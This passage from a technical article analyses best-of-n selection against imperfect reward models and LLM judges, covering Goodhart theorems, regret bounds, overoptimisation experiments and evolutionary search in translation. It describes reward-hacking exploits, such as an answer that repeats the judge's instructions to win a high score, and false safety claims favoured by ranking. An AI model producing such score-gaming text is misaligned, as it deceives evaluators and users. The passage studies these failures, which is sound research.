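Now suppose that 1% of the generator's texts are exploits, which get a proxy score of 10 although their quality is −2. An exploit might be an answer that repeats the judge's instructions back to it. The other 99% of texts are as before. Ordinary candidates practically never score 10, so an exploit wins whenever the program draws one. If $q_n$ is the winner's expected quality in the first example, the expected quality is now

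$$0.99^n\,q_n - 2\,(1-0.99^n)$$

| n | Chance that an exploit wins | Expected proxy score | Expected quality | Expected quality without exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.79 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 8% | 2.63 | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 15% | 3.61 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 47% | 6.49 | −0.08 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10.00 | −2.00 | 2.29 |

Quality peaks at just under 0.80 with 11 candidates. From about 61 candidates on, the program would get better quality by returning the first text it draws. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't show the decline in quality.

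An ordinary test of the score would hardly reveal the exploits. On random pairs of texts, the score's accuracy drops only from 75% to 73.6%, because few pairs contain an exploit. Best-of-64 selection draws 64 texts, so it is much more likely to include one. If exploits made up one text in 10,000, they would lower expected quality at n = 64 by only about 0.02 points. The safe number of candidates therefore depends on how rare the exploits are. If the rate is one in several thousand, a developer can't learn it from a few hundred rated texts.

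### Why the tail of the error matters

A text can get a high score because it is good or because the score is wrong, and selection by score favours whichever is more common among high scorers. In the first example, a score of 5 most often comes from a quality of about 2.5 and an error of about 2.5. The normal distribution thins out so fast that two fairly rare values are much more likely to occur together than one extremely rare value is to occur at all. In the second example, exploits make up 1% of all texts, 37% of those that score 3 or more, 81% of those that score 4 or more, and 98% of those that score 5 or more. This effect is called extremal Goodhart, and it gets worse as n grows because more of the selected texts have very high scores.

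*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a program that accepts a text only if its score reaches a threshold t, as Autonovel does when it redrafts a chapter until it passes. The paper works out what happens as t increases without bound. Raising t has much the same effect as raising n. The result depends on whether the error in the score has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws and the lognormal distribution have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has a light one.

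If the error is independent of quality, and its tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X+V \ge t] = E[V]$$

Extreme selection then does no better than a random draw. When two quantities have heavy tails, a very large sum almost always comes from one enormous value, and here that value is the error. The quality of the accepted text is left to chance. With independent error whose tail is light enough, and quality that has no upper limit, the same expectation goes to infinity. The normal distribution meets that condition, so the first example belongs here. (The theorem requires a slightly stronger condition for each kind of tail than the everyday definition.)

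Heavy tails also make the KL divergence a poor safeguard. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a score has a heavy tail under the original generator, a trained model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from that generator is arbitrarily close to zero. The model only has to produce enormously overrated texts slightly more often. In the examples above, best-of-16 has a KL divergence of about 1.84 nats with or without exploits, but its expected quality differs by almost half a point.

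In the independent case, quality returns to the average but never falls below it. The harm shown in the table occurs only when errors favour bad texts. If the exploits had average quality instead of −2, expected quality would be 1.06 at n = 16, 0.87 at n = 64 and practically zero at n = 1,000. Adding candidates would still erase the gain from selection, but the result would be no worse than a single draw.

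Selecting for high scores can fail to improve quality even when the errors average zero at every level of quality, as Kwa and colleagues show with a counterexample. Quality is standard normal. Texts with quality between −1 and 1 get a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, and all others get a score equal to their quality. The errors have light tails, yet the expected quality of accepted texts approaches zero, the average for all texts, as the threshold rises. About one draw in 3.5 million has a quality of 5 or more, while roughly one in 200 has a quality between −1 and 1 but scores 5 or more by mistake.

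Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were close to normally distributed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none above 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary output, so there was no sign of enormous scores. Sampling 16,000 texts can't rule out rarer errors, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Still, if reward models have light tails, independent error can't explain the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues found under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think that error and quality are dependent, but they leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

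Bounding the score does not solve the problem for best-of-n, because best-of-n uses only the order of the candidates. Kwa and colleagues mention bounding as a remedy in training. If the exploits scored 6 instead of 10, or if a formula squeezed all scores into the range from 0 to 1, the exploits would still win nearly every time the program drew one.

### The tail of the scores

The tail of the error is hard to observe because it requires knowing true quality. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, analyse something that a program can estimate for each prompt, the distribution of the proxy scores themselves. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and describe the top end with a number κ:

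$$P(\text{score} \ge 1-g) \approx g^{1/\kappa}$$

where g is the distance from the maximum score. With κ = 4, 56% of texts score within 0.1 of the maximum, and with κ = ¼, only one in 10,000 does. Hsu and colleagues call the first case heavy-tailed and the second light-tailed. This differs from the usage of Kwa and colleagues, for whom a heavy tail means rare but enormous errors. A bounded score can't have a heavy tail in that sense.

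Their upper bound on the loss weighs two things against each other. Selection gains proxy score, and it also amplifies the score's error by shifting weight towards a few texts. If ε is the root-mean-square error of the score on the generator's ordinary output, and a selection rule multiplies the probability of each text in proportion to a weight w, the error term is

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{E[w^2]}}{E[w]}$$

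For best-of-n, the weight is the density $nu^{n-1}$ from earlier, and the error term is about ε√(n/2). If ε is 0.1 and n is 16, the error term is 0.29. With κ = ¼, the average text scores 0.2 and selection raises the expected proxy score by 0.35, which is more than the possible error. With κ = 4, the average text scores 0.8, so selection can gain at most 0.2, which is less than the possible error. Hsu and colleagues conclude that picking the top score is reasonable for light-tailed prompts, but that a more cautious rule is needed for heavy-tailed ones.

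This makes sense when most candidates score close to the maximum, since there is little left to gain and much to lose if the top scores are wrong. But the argument compares upper bounds on the loss, and the rule with the better bound may not do better in practice. It also uses one average error for all texts, whereas the exploits in the earlier example do harm because the error is concentrated in the highest scores. One can't tell from the shape of the score distribution alone whether a cluster near the maximum is made up of excellent texts or exploits.

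### When a decline is inevitable

The results on heavy tails describe errors that are independent of quality. Khalaf and colleagues drop that assumption and work directly with q(u), the average true quality of texts at proxy rank u. The expected quality of the best of n is then

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du$$

What happens at large n depends on the slope of q at the very top:

$$q'(1) < 0 \;\Rightarrow\; f(n) \text{ eventually falls as } n \text{ grows}$$

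In words, if higher scores go with lower quality among the very highest scorers, enough candidates will always make the result worse. The reason is that the winner's average rank is n/(n+1), which is 1/(n+1) below the top. For large n, therefore,

$$f(n) \approx q(1) - \frac{q'(1)}{n+1}$$

If the slope is negative, the second term adds to quality, but by less as n grows, so quality falls towards q(1), the quality of the top-ranked texts. This limit may be far above or far below the quality of a random text, so the decline, though inevitable, isn't necessarily harmful.

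Khalaf and colleagues also claim that f has at most one turning point, so a developer who finds a peak would have found the best n. This is true if q turns only once, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose quality is 0 for the bottom 90% of ranks, 1 for the next 9%, 0 for the next 0.99% and 2 for the top 0.01%. Expected quality rises to 0.71 at 25 candidates, falls to about 0.10 at 400 and reaches 1.26 at 10,000. Smoothing the steps would not change this pattern. Few developers would try 10,000 candidates, so the first peak is still the practical choice.

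The same researchers' condition for a rise followed by a fall also requires q to increase at the bottom of the ranking, $q'(0) > 0$. This is less useful than the condition at the top, because q could peak among low scorers, and selection could then lower quality from the first extra candidate. The slope at the top is difficult to check, though, because best-of-64 mostly returns texts from the top few percent, and only about three of 200 human-rated texts belong to the top 64th.

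### How large the loss can get

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how bad the result can be when the only thing known about the score is its average error. They measure this as the mean squared error on the generator's ordinary output:

$$\varepsilon^2 = E\left[(\text{proxy score} - \text{true quality})^2\right]$$

Regret measures failure as the expected quality of texts from some better source minus that of the text the program returns. The better source might, for example, produce only texts from the best sixteenth of the generator's output.

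Any selection rule has a minimum regret in the worst case. It depends on coverage, C, which is the average, over texts from the better source, of how many times more likely that source is to write them than the generator. For the best sixteenth, C is 16. Huang and colleagues prove that for any rule there is some combination of true quality and proxy score with

$$\text{regret} \ge \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

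With C = 16, this equals ε. If the score is typically off by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, no rule is guaranteed to come within 0.1 of the better source.

Best-of-n can do much worse than this minimum, because its worst-case regret grows with n. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, put the two facts side by side: best-of-n's win rate by the proxy is n/(n+1), while its regret can grow in proportion to

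$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 n}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The rate follows from the density $nu^{n-1}$, which is never greater than n. Best-of-n can make a text at most n times as likely as before, so the mean squared error among winners is at most $n\varepsilon^2$.

The error can come close to that limit. Suppose that one text in 64 has a true quality of 0.2 but a proxy score of 1, and every other text is correctly scored below 1. The root-mean-square error over all texts is √(0.8²/64), or 0.1. Best-of-4 returns an overrated text 6% of the time. Best-of-64 returns one 63% of the time, so most of the texts its users see have an error of 0.8.

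These are worst cases, and the worst arrangement of errors is different for each n. For any one score, regret can't grow forever, since quality is bounded. The first worked example has a large mean squared error but shows no decline. Huang and colleagues show that a small average error doesn't guarantee safety at large n. They also show that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any rule under a strict form of coverage, where no text is more than a fixed number of times as likely under the better source as under the sampled one. Under the weaker form, which limits only the average ratio, best-of-n is not optimal, and they propose a different selection rule that is.

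### The same question measured by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute how much that last result matters in practice. Block is also an author of the earlier paper. The two papers differ in what they assume about the score's accuracy. Huang and colleagues assume a small squared error, while Sriraman and Block assume that the proxy and true quality seldom disagree about which of two random texts is better. Their pairwise error is

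$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} = E\left|\phi_{\text{proxy}}(y,y') - \phi_{\text{true}}(y,y')\right|$$

where φ is 1 if the first text is better, ½ for a tie and 0 if it is worse. They measure performance in the same way, by how often the returned text is truly better than a fresh sample, instead of by its average quality. Under these assumptions they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. Because the assumptions differ, the new theorem doesn't contradict the old one.

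They justify the change by arguing that people train reward models on comparisons, so the numerical value of true quality may have no clear meaning. Squared error also depends on the scale of the score, which best-of-n ignores. If the exploits in the second worked example scored 100 instead of 10, the mean squared error would rise from 2.4 to 105, but the pairwise error would stay at 26% and best-of-n would return the same texts.

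Both papers agree that too many candidates can make the result worse. A simple bound shows why this remains true for win rates. The winner's density is at most n times the generator's, so the disagreement between proxy and true quality can grow at most n-fold, and

$$\text{true win rate} \ge \frac{n}{n+1} - n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$$

With a pairwise error of 1%, the guarantee peaks at 81% at n = 9 and drops to 34% by n = 64. It is useless at realistic error rates. The best reward model in *RMGAP* got about 30% of pairs wrong, and with that error the guarantee never reaches 50%. The first worked example has a pairwise error of 25% and a true win rate of 83% at n = 16, so a worst-case guarantee can be far below the win rate under ordinary noise.

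Win rate, however, doesn't reflect how bad a bad text is. In the second worked example, best-of-16 beats a fresh sample about 72% of the time by true quality. If the exploits had a quality of −20 instead of −2, the win rate would drop only to 71%, but expected quality would fall from 0.77 to −1.9. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error can't guarantee a good average. Win rate may be the better measure for chat replies, where a bad answer wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, but average quality matters more for medical leaflets, where one text in seven with a dangerous dose would outweigh any improvement in the other six.

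## What best-of-n experiments have found

Experiments mostly find that using a proxy score to choose among a handful of candidates improves quality, though far less than it could. As the number of candidates grows into the thousands, quality can peak and then fall.

### A judge choosing among four answers

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much of the possible improvement an LLM judge captures. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, three from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and one from a larger Llama model. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg used the dataset's reference score as the measure of true quality, but acknowledges that it is also a proxy.

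The main measure, recovery, compares the judge's choice with a random choice and with the best one available:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

where each Q is an average quality. A judge that chooses at random scores 0%, and one that always finds the best answer scores 100%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It chose the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Selection did improve the answers, but it missed nearly four fifths of the possible gain.

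Developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset, but that check would not have revealed this. The correlation here was 0.47, which looks respectable but mostly reflects differences between prompts. A judge whose scores reflect only how hard each prompt is can correlate well with quality over the dataset and still be no help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

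In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in quality and 74% of the variance in the judge's marks. After subtracting each prompt's average from both, the correlation was only 0.27. The overall correlation combines the two levels:

$$r = \sqrt{B_J B_Q}\;r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-B_J)(1-B_Q)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

where $B_J$ and $B_Q$ are the shares of variance between prompts, for the judge's marks and for quality. The second term comes to 0.22 × 0.27, or 0.06. A judge that ranked the answers to each prompt at random would therefore still reach an overall correlation of 0.41, and one whose marks tracked quality perfectly within each prompt would reach only 0.63.

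The within-prompt correlation is a much better guide, because it roughly equals recovery. If marks and quality are normally distributed among a prompt's candidates, with correlation r, the candidate with the highest mark has on average r times the advantage of the best candidate, whatever n is. Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 prompts, and their results follow this rule closely:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
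|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The spread is wide, so the choice of judge matters a lot, and 21% is not a fixed limit for judges. The rule predicts 27% for GPT-5, somewhat more than the measured 21%. The distribution of GPT-5's scores may explain the difference. A judge that gives most answers the same high score and a few a low one can have a decent correlation because it spots bad answers, but best-of-n depends on telling good answers apart.

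The overall correlation can also easily rise without the judge getting any better. The dataset included a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Adding these answers raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, because avoiding a terrible answer counts as a gain. A high correlation on a benchmark with many obviously bad texts is therefore weak evidence that a judge can choose well among sixteen decent ones. When Landesberg recalibrated the marks to fit the reference scores without changing their order, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average across the five judges, but recovery hardly changed.

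Recovery can also be low when answers are objectively right or wrong. On 512 maths problems with 32 answers each, recovery was 30%, again in line with a within-prompt correlation of 0.30.

The main test may not reflect ordinary best-of-n, because its candidates came from two models and two sets of instructions, whereas best-of-n normally draws them all from one generator. In a trial with 24 prompts and four answers from a single model, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference, recovery was only 2.2%. But scaling the main study's margin of error to 24 prompts gives about 30 points either way, so the trial is too small to show whether choosing among one model's answers is harder.

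### Ties, and whether comparing pairs breaks them

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different ones. In 67% of pairs, both answers got the same score. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the highest score, so the final choice among them was random.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found the same crowding near the top of the scale in 12 other judges. For each of 5,000 prompts, they had one answer that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected, and the judges marked each answer without seeing the other. On a scale from 1 to 10, Qwen2.5 70B, an open model from Alibaba, gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. The marks were also unstable. Each judge marked every answer ten times, and even the most consistent judges gave an answer its most common mark less than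 80% of the time.

A finer scale helps a little. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied in 42.5%. On a scale from 1 to 10, the figures were 61.2% and 27.1%. If a coin toss settles each tie, accuracy rises only from 71% to 75%, because some of the earlier ties become errors.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly seems a more natural solution, since it forces a choice. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs:

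| Method | Ties | Correct, counting ties as half | Recovery, best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate marks | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Much of the gain came from pairs in which GPT-5 had given both answers the same mark when marking them separately. In 3,662 of these tied pairs, one answer had a better reference score. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it nearly always chose one, with an accuracy of 78.5%, so it could often identify the better answer even though it had marked both the same.

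The 61.2% may be inflated, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs include a deliberately unhelpful answer, and nearly any judge gets those pairs right. Both recovery figures equal twice the share of correct choices minus one, so they count every pair equally, however large the gap in quality, and aren't directly comparable with the 21.0% from the best-of-4 test.

The advantage of comparisons also disappeared when the judge had to choose among four answers. Comparing every pair took six calls per prompt, instead of four for marking each answer separately, and used more than twice as many tokens. With GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% from comparisons and 26.2% from separate marks. With GPT-5, on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. A larger test on 3,741 prompts had favored comparisons, with 51.3% against 20.7% from marks, but hardly any of those prompts had all six comparisons.

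None of these results settles the question, because the complete tests are small and chance alone can't explain the gap between GPT-5's 79.8% and its 21.0% in the main study. A developer who wants to use pairwise judging should test it with the number of candidates the program will draw, because a good result with two doesn't carry over to four.

Landesberg sees GPT-5's coarse marks as a major cause of low recovery but not the only one, because rounding them to 20 levels changed nothing. That test is weak because GPT-5 was already using only about 20 levels, so rounding removed almost no detail.

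### Choosing the best story

Fiction is a harder case, because there is no right answer to check against and readers disagree. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from a Reddit forum where people post short stories in reply to prompts. Its test has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, and the story with more votes counts as the better one. Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later and had less time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs for length.

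The best LLM judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, while small open models agreed 56% to 60% of the time. Models the researchers trained on 43,827 similar pairs reached 78%. Training a judge to write out its reasoning first, which often helps in maths, lowered its accuracy to 72%.

Before the pairs were balanced for length, the more popular story was the longer one in 65% of them, and a reward model trained on such data scored the longer story higher in most cases. A program that used this model to select stories would have favored padded ones.

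Fein and colleagues then tested their reward model on best-of-n selection. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. When 46 people compared its top-ranked story with its bottom-ranked one, they preferred the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%. The best LLM judge did no better than chance on these pairs.

That is a small difference for the two stories the reward model scored furthest apart. The relevant comparison for best-of-64 is with an ordinary draw, not the worst of 64. If an ordinary story lies halfway between the two on the Bradley–Terry scale, readers would prefer the selected story to it only about 54% of the time. The reward model may have lost accuracy because it was trained on human writing, or because stories by the same two models differ less than stories by strangers on Reddit. Either way, 78% agreement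 on the benchmark is a poor predictor of the gain from selection.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scoring models could pick the preferred story out of four. GPT-4o did best among the existing models, picking correctly in 66.3% of 1,133 sets. Several reward models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, and the worst scored 14.9%. Noise alone can't explain a score that far below chance, so the model must consistently reward some trait that is less common in the preferred stories.

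Part of the reason seems to be that the existing models favor machine-written stories. They did worse when the preferred story was by a person and its rivals were by language models. The comparison between LLM judges and reward models may give the judges an advantage, though, because four language models proposed most of the rankings of machine-written stories, which people then checked.

Xia and colleagues also trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Its better version scored 75.0% on the benchmark. They then ran a best-of-16 test in which Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two people ranked all 16 stories for each premise, and a third settled disagreements. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, StoryReward chose the lower-ranked story less than 30% of the time.

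This is good evidence that training on stories improves selection, since people ranked every candidate without knowing which one a reward model would choose. But the experiment only compares reward models with each other. If the others chose little better than at random, StoryReward could beat them and still miss most of the possible gain. A comparison with a random story, or with the story people ranked first, would show how much best-of-16 helps.

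### What judges favour

Random errors in a judge mostly waste candidates, but a consistent preference is more of a problem because a larger pool is more likely to include text that fits that preference.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested whether two recent models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, favor machine-written text when judging. They removed a section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from high-quality academic papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. A model judge then compared the replacement with the original, in both orders. The judges preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges scored the two versions against a rubric that GPT-5.6 had generated for the paper, the replacement won every time.

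The rubrics help explain this. Rubrics of this kind tend to list the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. The models' sections covered most of the list by restating material from the whole paper, while the human authors had left out whatever belonged in other sections. This restraint counted as an omission under the rubric, even though it is good for readers.

Li and colleagues treat the human-written section as better because it comes from a selected paper by experts. That is reasonable on average, though it may not hold for every abstract. The result bears only indirectly on best-of-n, where all the candidates are usually machine-written. But the draft that crams in the most would presumably score highest on the same rubric, so selection would make the abstracts more crowded.

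Judges may also reward predictable prose. Training a raw language model to be an assistant makes its writing more predictable, and might also make it prefer predictable writing when it judges. Selection would then favour the blandest of the sixteen stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* using OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two small open model families whose intermediate versions are public. They had every version write short stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family.

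The trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr, as measured by a model from the other family. When the judges chose the better of two stories, training did not increase any judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one by even one percentage point. With only ten prompts, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The upper bound on the increase is about 5 percentage points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

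This makes a hidden preference for bland prose less likely, at least in models of this size. It doesn't conflict with the results from *StoryAlign* or from Li and colleagues, because machine writing differs from human writing in more ways than predictability.

The same experiment also found preferences about length that selection could amplify. When judges were asked which story was more creative, training made them favour longer stories more strongly. Doubling a story's length raised its chance of winning by about 14 percentage points with Zephyr's final version, compared with about 8 with the untrained version. Results were mixed when judges were asked which story was better, because OLMo-2's trained judges leaned towards shorter stories.

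The word "creative" also made trained judges fail a basic test, in which Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words they had shuffled. When asked which text was better, every judge chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, no trained judge reliably chose the real story, and one version of Zephyr chose the shuffled text 87% of the time. A best-of-n program using that judge and question would select scrambled text if the generator produced any.

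The judges' choices also depended little on the prompt. When one of two stories had been written for a different prompt, they chose the story that matched the prompt in only 50% to 70% of cases, even when asked which was better. Larger judges probably do better, but this is easy to check. A few dozen deliberately ruined texts will show whether a judge detects the faults that matter.

### Thousands of candidates

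Experiments with human raters can't easily go far beyond 64 candidates, because finding where quality starts to fall takes a huge number of ratings. Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. In the main experiments, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote answers to a wide range of instructions. A proxy then chose the best of n answers, and the gold model scored that choice.

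The design imitates the usual situation, in which a reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons, except that the researchers could get the "human" opinion of any answer at almost no cost.

As n grew, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that one formula fitted the gold score for every size of proxy:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

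R is the gain in gold score over a single draw, measured in standard deviations, and KL is the divergence $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The constant α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly the proxy's faults then reduce it.

The researchers found the formula by trial and error, so it might only describe the data it was fitted to. To test it, they chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000 and only then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000. They report that it predicted the new results accurately, which is stronger evidence than a good fit. However, although the maximum n grew 60-fold, the maximum d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2.

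Ordinary noise would produce the linear part, αd. In the first worked example of the previous section, where the score's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, quality divided by d stays between 0.91 and 0.94 from n = 4 to n = 1,000. The formula nearly fits that example with α = 0.93 and β = 0, and quality never declines as d grows. So β measures effects that this kind of noise doesn't produce.

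### Where the peak lies

Quality peaks where the slope of R is zero:

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\max} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats. Solving $\log n - (n-1)/n = 4$ gives n ≈ 147.

| n | d | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
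| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is very flat. Any n from 17 to about 2,800 gives at least 90% of the maximum gain, so going from 16 candidates to the peak at 147 adds little, though it takes nine times as many candidates. The decline past the peak is also slow. Best-of-60,000 is still slightly better than best-of-4, and with these values it would take about 24 million candidates to do no better than a single draw.

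However, the position of the peak is extremely sensitive to the constants. If β doubles to 0.5, quality peaks at about 6 candidates. If β halves to 0.125, the peak moves to about 24 million candidates, too many to reach in practice. Because d depends on the square root of the logarithm of n, a modest change in d requires an enormous change in n. A developer therefore can't use the best n from someone else's experiment, even one with a similar reward model.

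Gao and colleagues found that both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which allowed them to predict the height of the peak for other sizes. More training data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance.

The size of the generator mattered less than the researchers expected. Selection improved the answers of a 6-billion-parameter model less than those of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, presumably because the larger model's answers were better to begin with. But quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same, so the proxy's faults were no easier to exploit with the larger model.

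Reinforcement learning against the same proxies also led to a peak and a decline, but along a different curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Training produced much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, good or bad. Compared at equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though training reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

### What the law leaves out

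The main weakness of the experiment is that its gold scores come from a reward model rather than from people. This model has the same architecture as the proxies and has its own flaws. If it overrates long answers, proxies trained on its labels will tend to do the same, and selecting longer answers will raise both scores. This would count as an improvement in the experiment, though human readers might see padding. The gap between proxy scores and real quality may therefore be wider than the gold scores suggest.

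The cause of the decline is also uncertain. Kwa and colleagues suspect it comes from errors that depend on quality, and the size of such errors could differ between reward models. The general pattern of a rise and then a fall seems more reliable than the exact formula, and constants measured on GPT-3 models can't be used to predict those of current models.

The human evidence is too limited to check the peak. *LitBench* compared the top and bottom of 64 stories, and *StoryAlign* compared different selectors at n = 16. Neither measured how human ratings of the winner change as n grows, which a direct test of the law would require.

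A smooth curve for average quality can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose the kettle shop adds a gate that rejects descriptions claiming a safety certificate the kettle doesn't have. One draft in ten makes the claim, and the gate catches 95% of them, so one draft in 200 gets through with it. Suppose also that the reward model scores the claim so highly that any draft containing it outranks every honest one.

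The shop then publishes a false claim whenever at least one gets past the gate. This happens for 8% of products with 16 candidates and 27% with 64. Without any gate or selection, the figure would have been 10%. The gate is still as accurate on each draft, but the ranking favors the false claims it misses. If certificates didn't affect the reward model's scores, the rate would stay near 0.5% at any n. A developer therefore has to measure the gate's failures among the winning texts, because its error rate on ordinary drafts can be far lower.

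## How evolutionary search works, and what it did to machine translation

Best-of-n can exploit a flaw in its score only if one of the drafts happens to contain a fault that the score rewards. Evolutionary search keeps altering the drafts, so it can introduce such a fault word by word, or build a better text than any the generator wrote. Machine translation offers unusually detailed evidence on which of these happens, because the field has many automatic metrics and researchers can optimise one and check the result against others.

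### One generation, step by step

Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, used a genetic algorithm, the classic form of evolutionary search, to improve English translations of Czech news. For each sentence, their program does the following:

1. Initial population: a translation model writes 40 versions, 20 by beam search, which looks for highly probable wordings, and 20 by random sampling. The program copies each one 50 times, for a population of 2,000.
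2. Fitness: one or more translation metrics score every text.
3. Selection: for each text, the program picks two others at random, and the fittest of the three becomes a parent. This is tournament selection.
4. Crossover: the program pairs up the parents. In about one pair out of ten, it cuts both texts at the same random position and swaps the endings.
5. Mutation: it replaces random tokens (words or parts of words) with others from a fixed list, and occasionally adds or deletes one. On average, a text changes by about one token or less.
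6. The resulting 2,000 texts replace the old population, and the program returns to step 2. It runs for 300 generations.

Suppose the parents are "He went to see them" and "I saw my house". Cutting both after the first word gives "He saw my house" and "I went to see them", which are both good English. Cutting after the third word gives "He went to house" and "I saw my see them". Crossover and mutation ignore grammar and meaning, so the fitness function has to filter out the nonsense.

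A tournament of three draws three texts at random from the population and keeps the fittest, as in best-of-3 sampling. The fittest text in the population gets three copies on average, and a text from the bottom half wins in one tournament out of eight.

### Rewriting instead of random changes

Most random replacements damage a text, and progress depends on the few that raise the score. A language model can instead reword a whole sentence and keep it grammatical. It can also use a judge's comments. If the judge writes that a kettle description omits the voltage, the model can add it in the next version, whereas random mutation would have to produce the right words by chance.

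Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, measured how much such comments help. Their program, MADE, evolved code for drawing charts, which an LLM judge scored out of 100. A model's single attempts averaged 46.2. Evolution reached 54.3 when the rewriting model was given only the judge's scores and 59.9 when it was also given the comments, so the comments account for about two fifths of the gain. The comments also steer the rewriting toward what this particular judge rewards. If they tend to call for more detail, the program will produce longer texts, whether or not they are better.

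Language models differ in how well they alter candidates in an evolutionary search. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, had 15 models make the alterations in otherwise identical searches on eight tasks. Two tasks evolved prompts, and the others evolved solutions such as delivery routes and equations. Models that were equally good at solving a task in one attempt could have very different scores after 30 generations of search. The best models made frequent small improvements and kept the search close to candidates that had already scored well. The novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final score.

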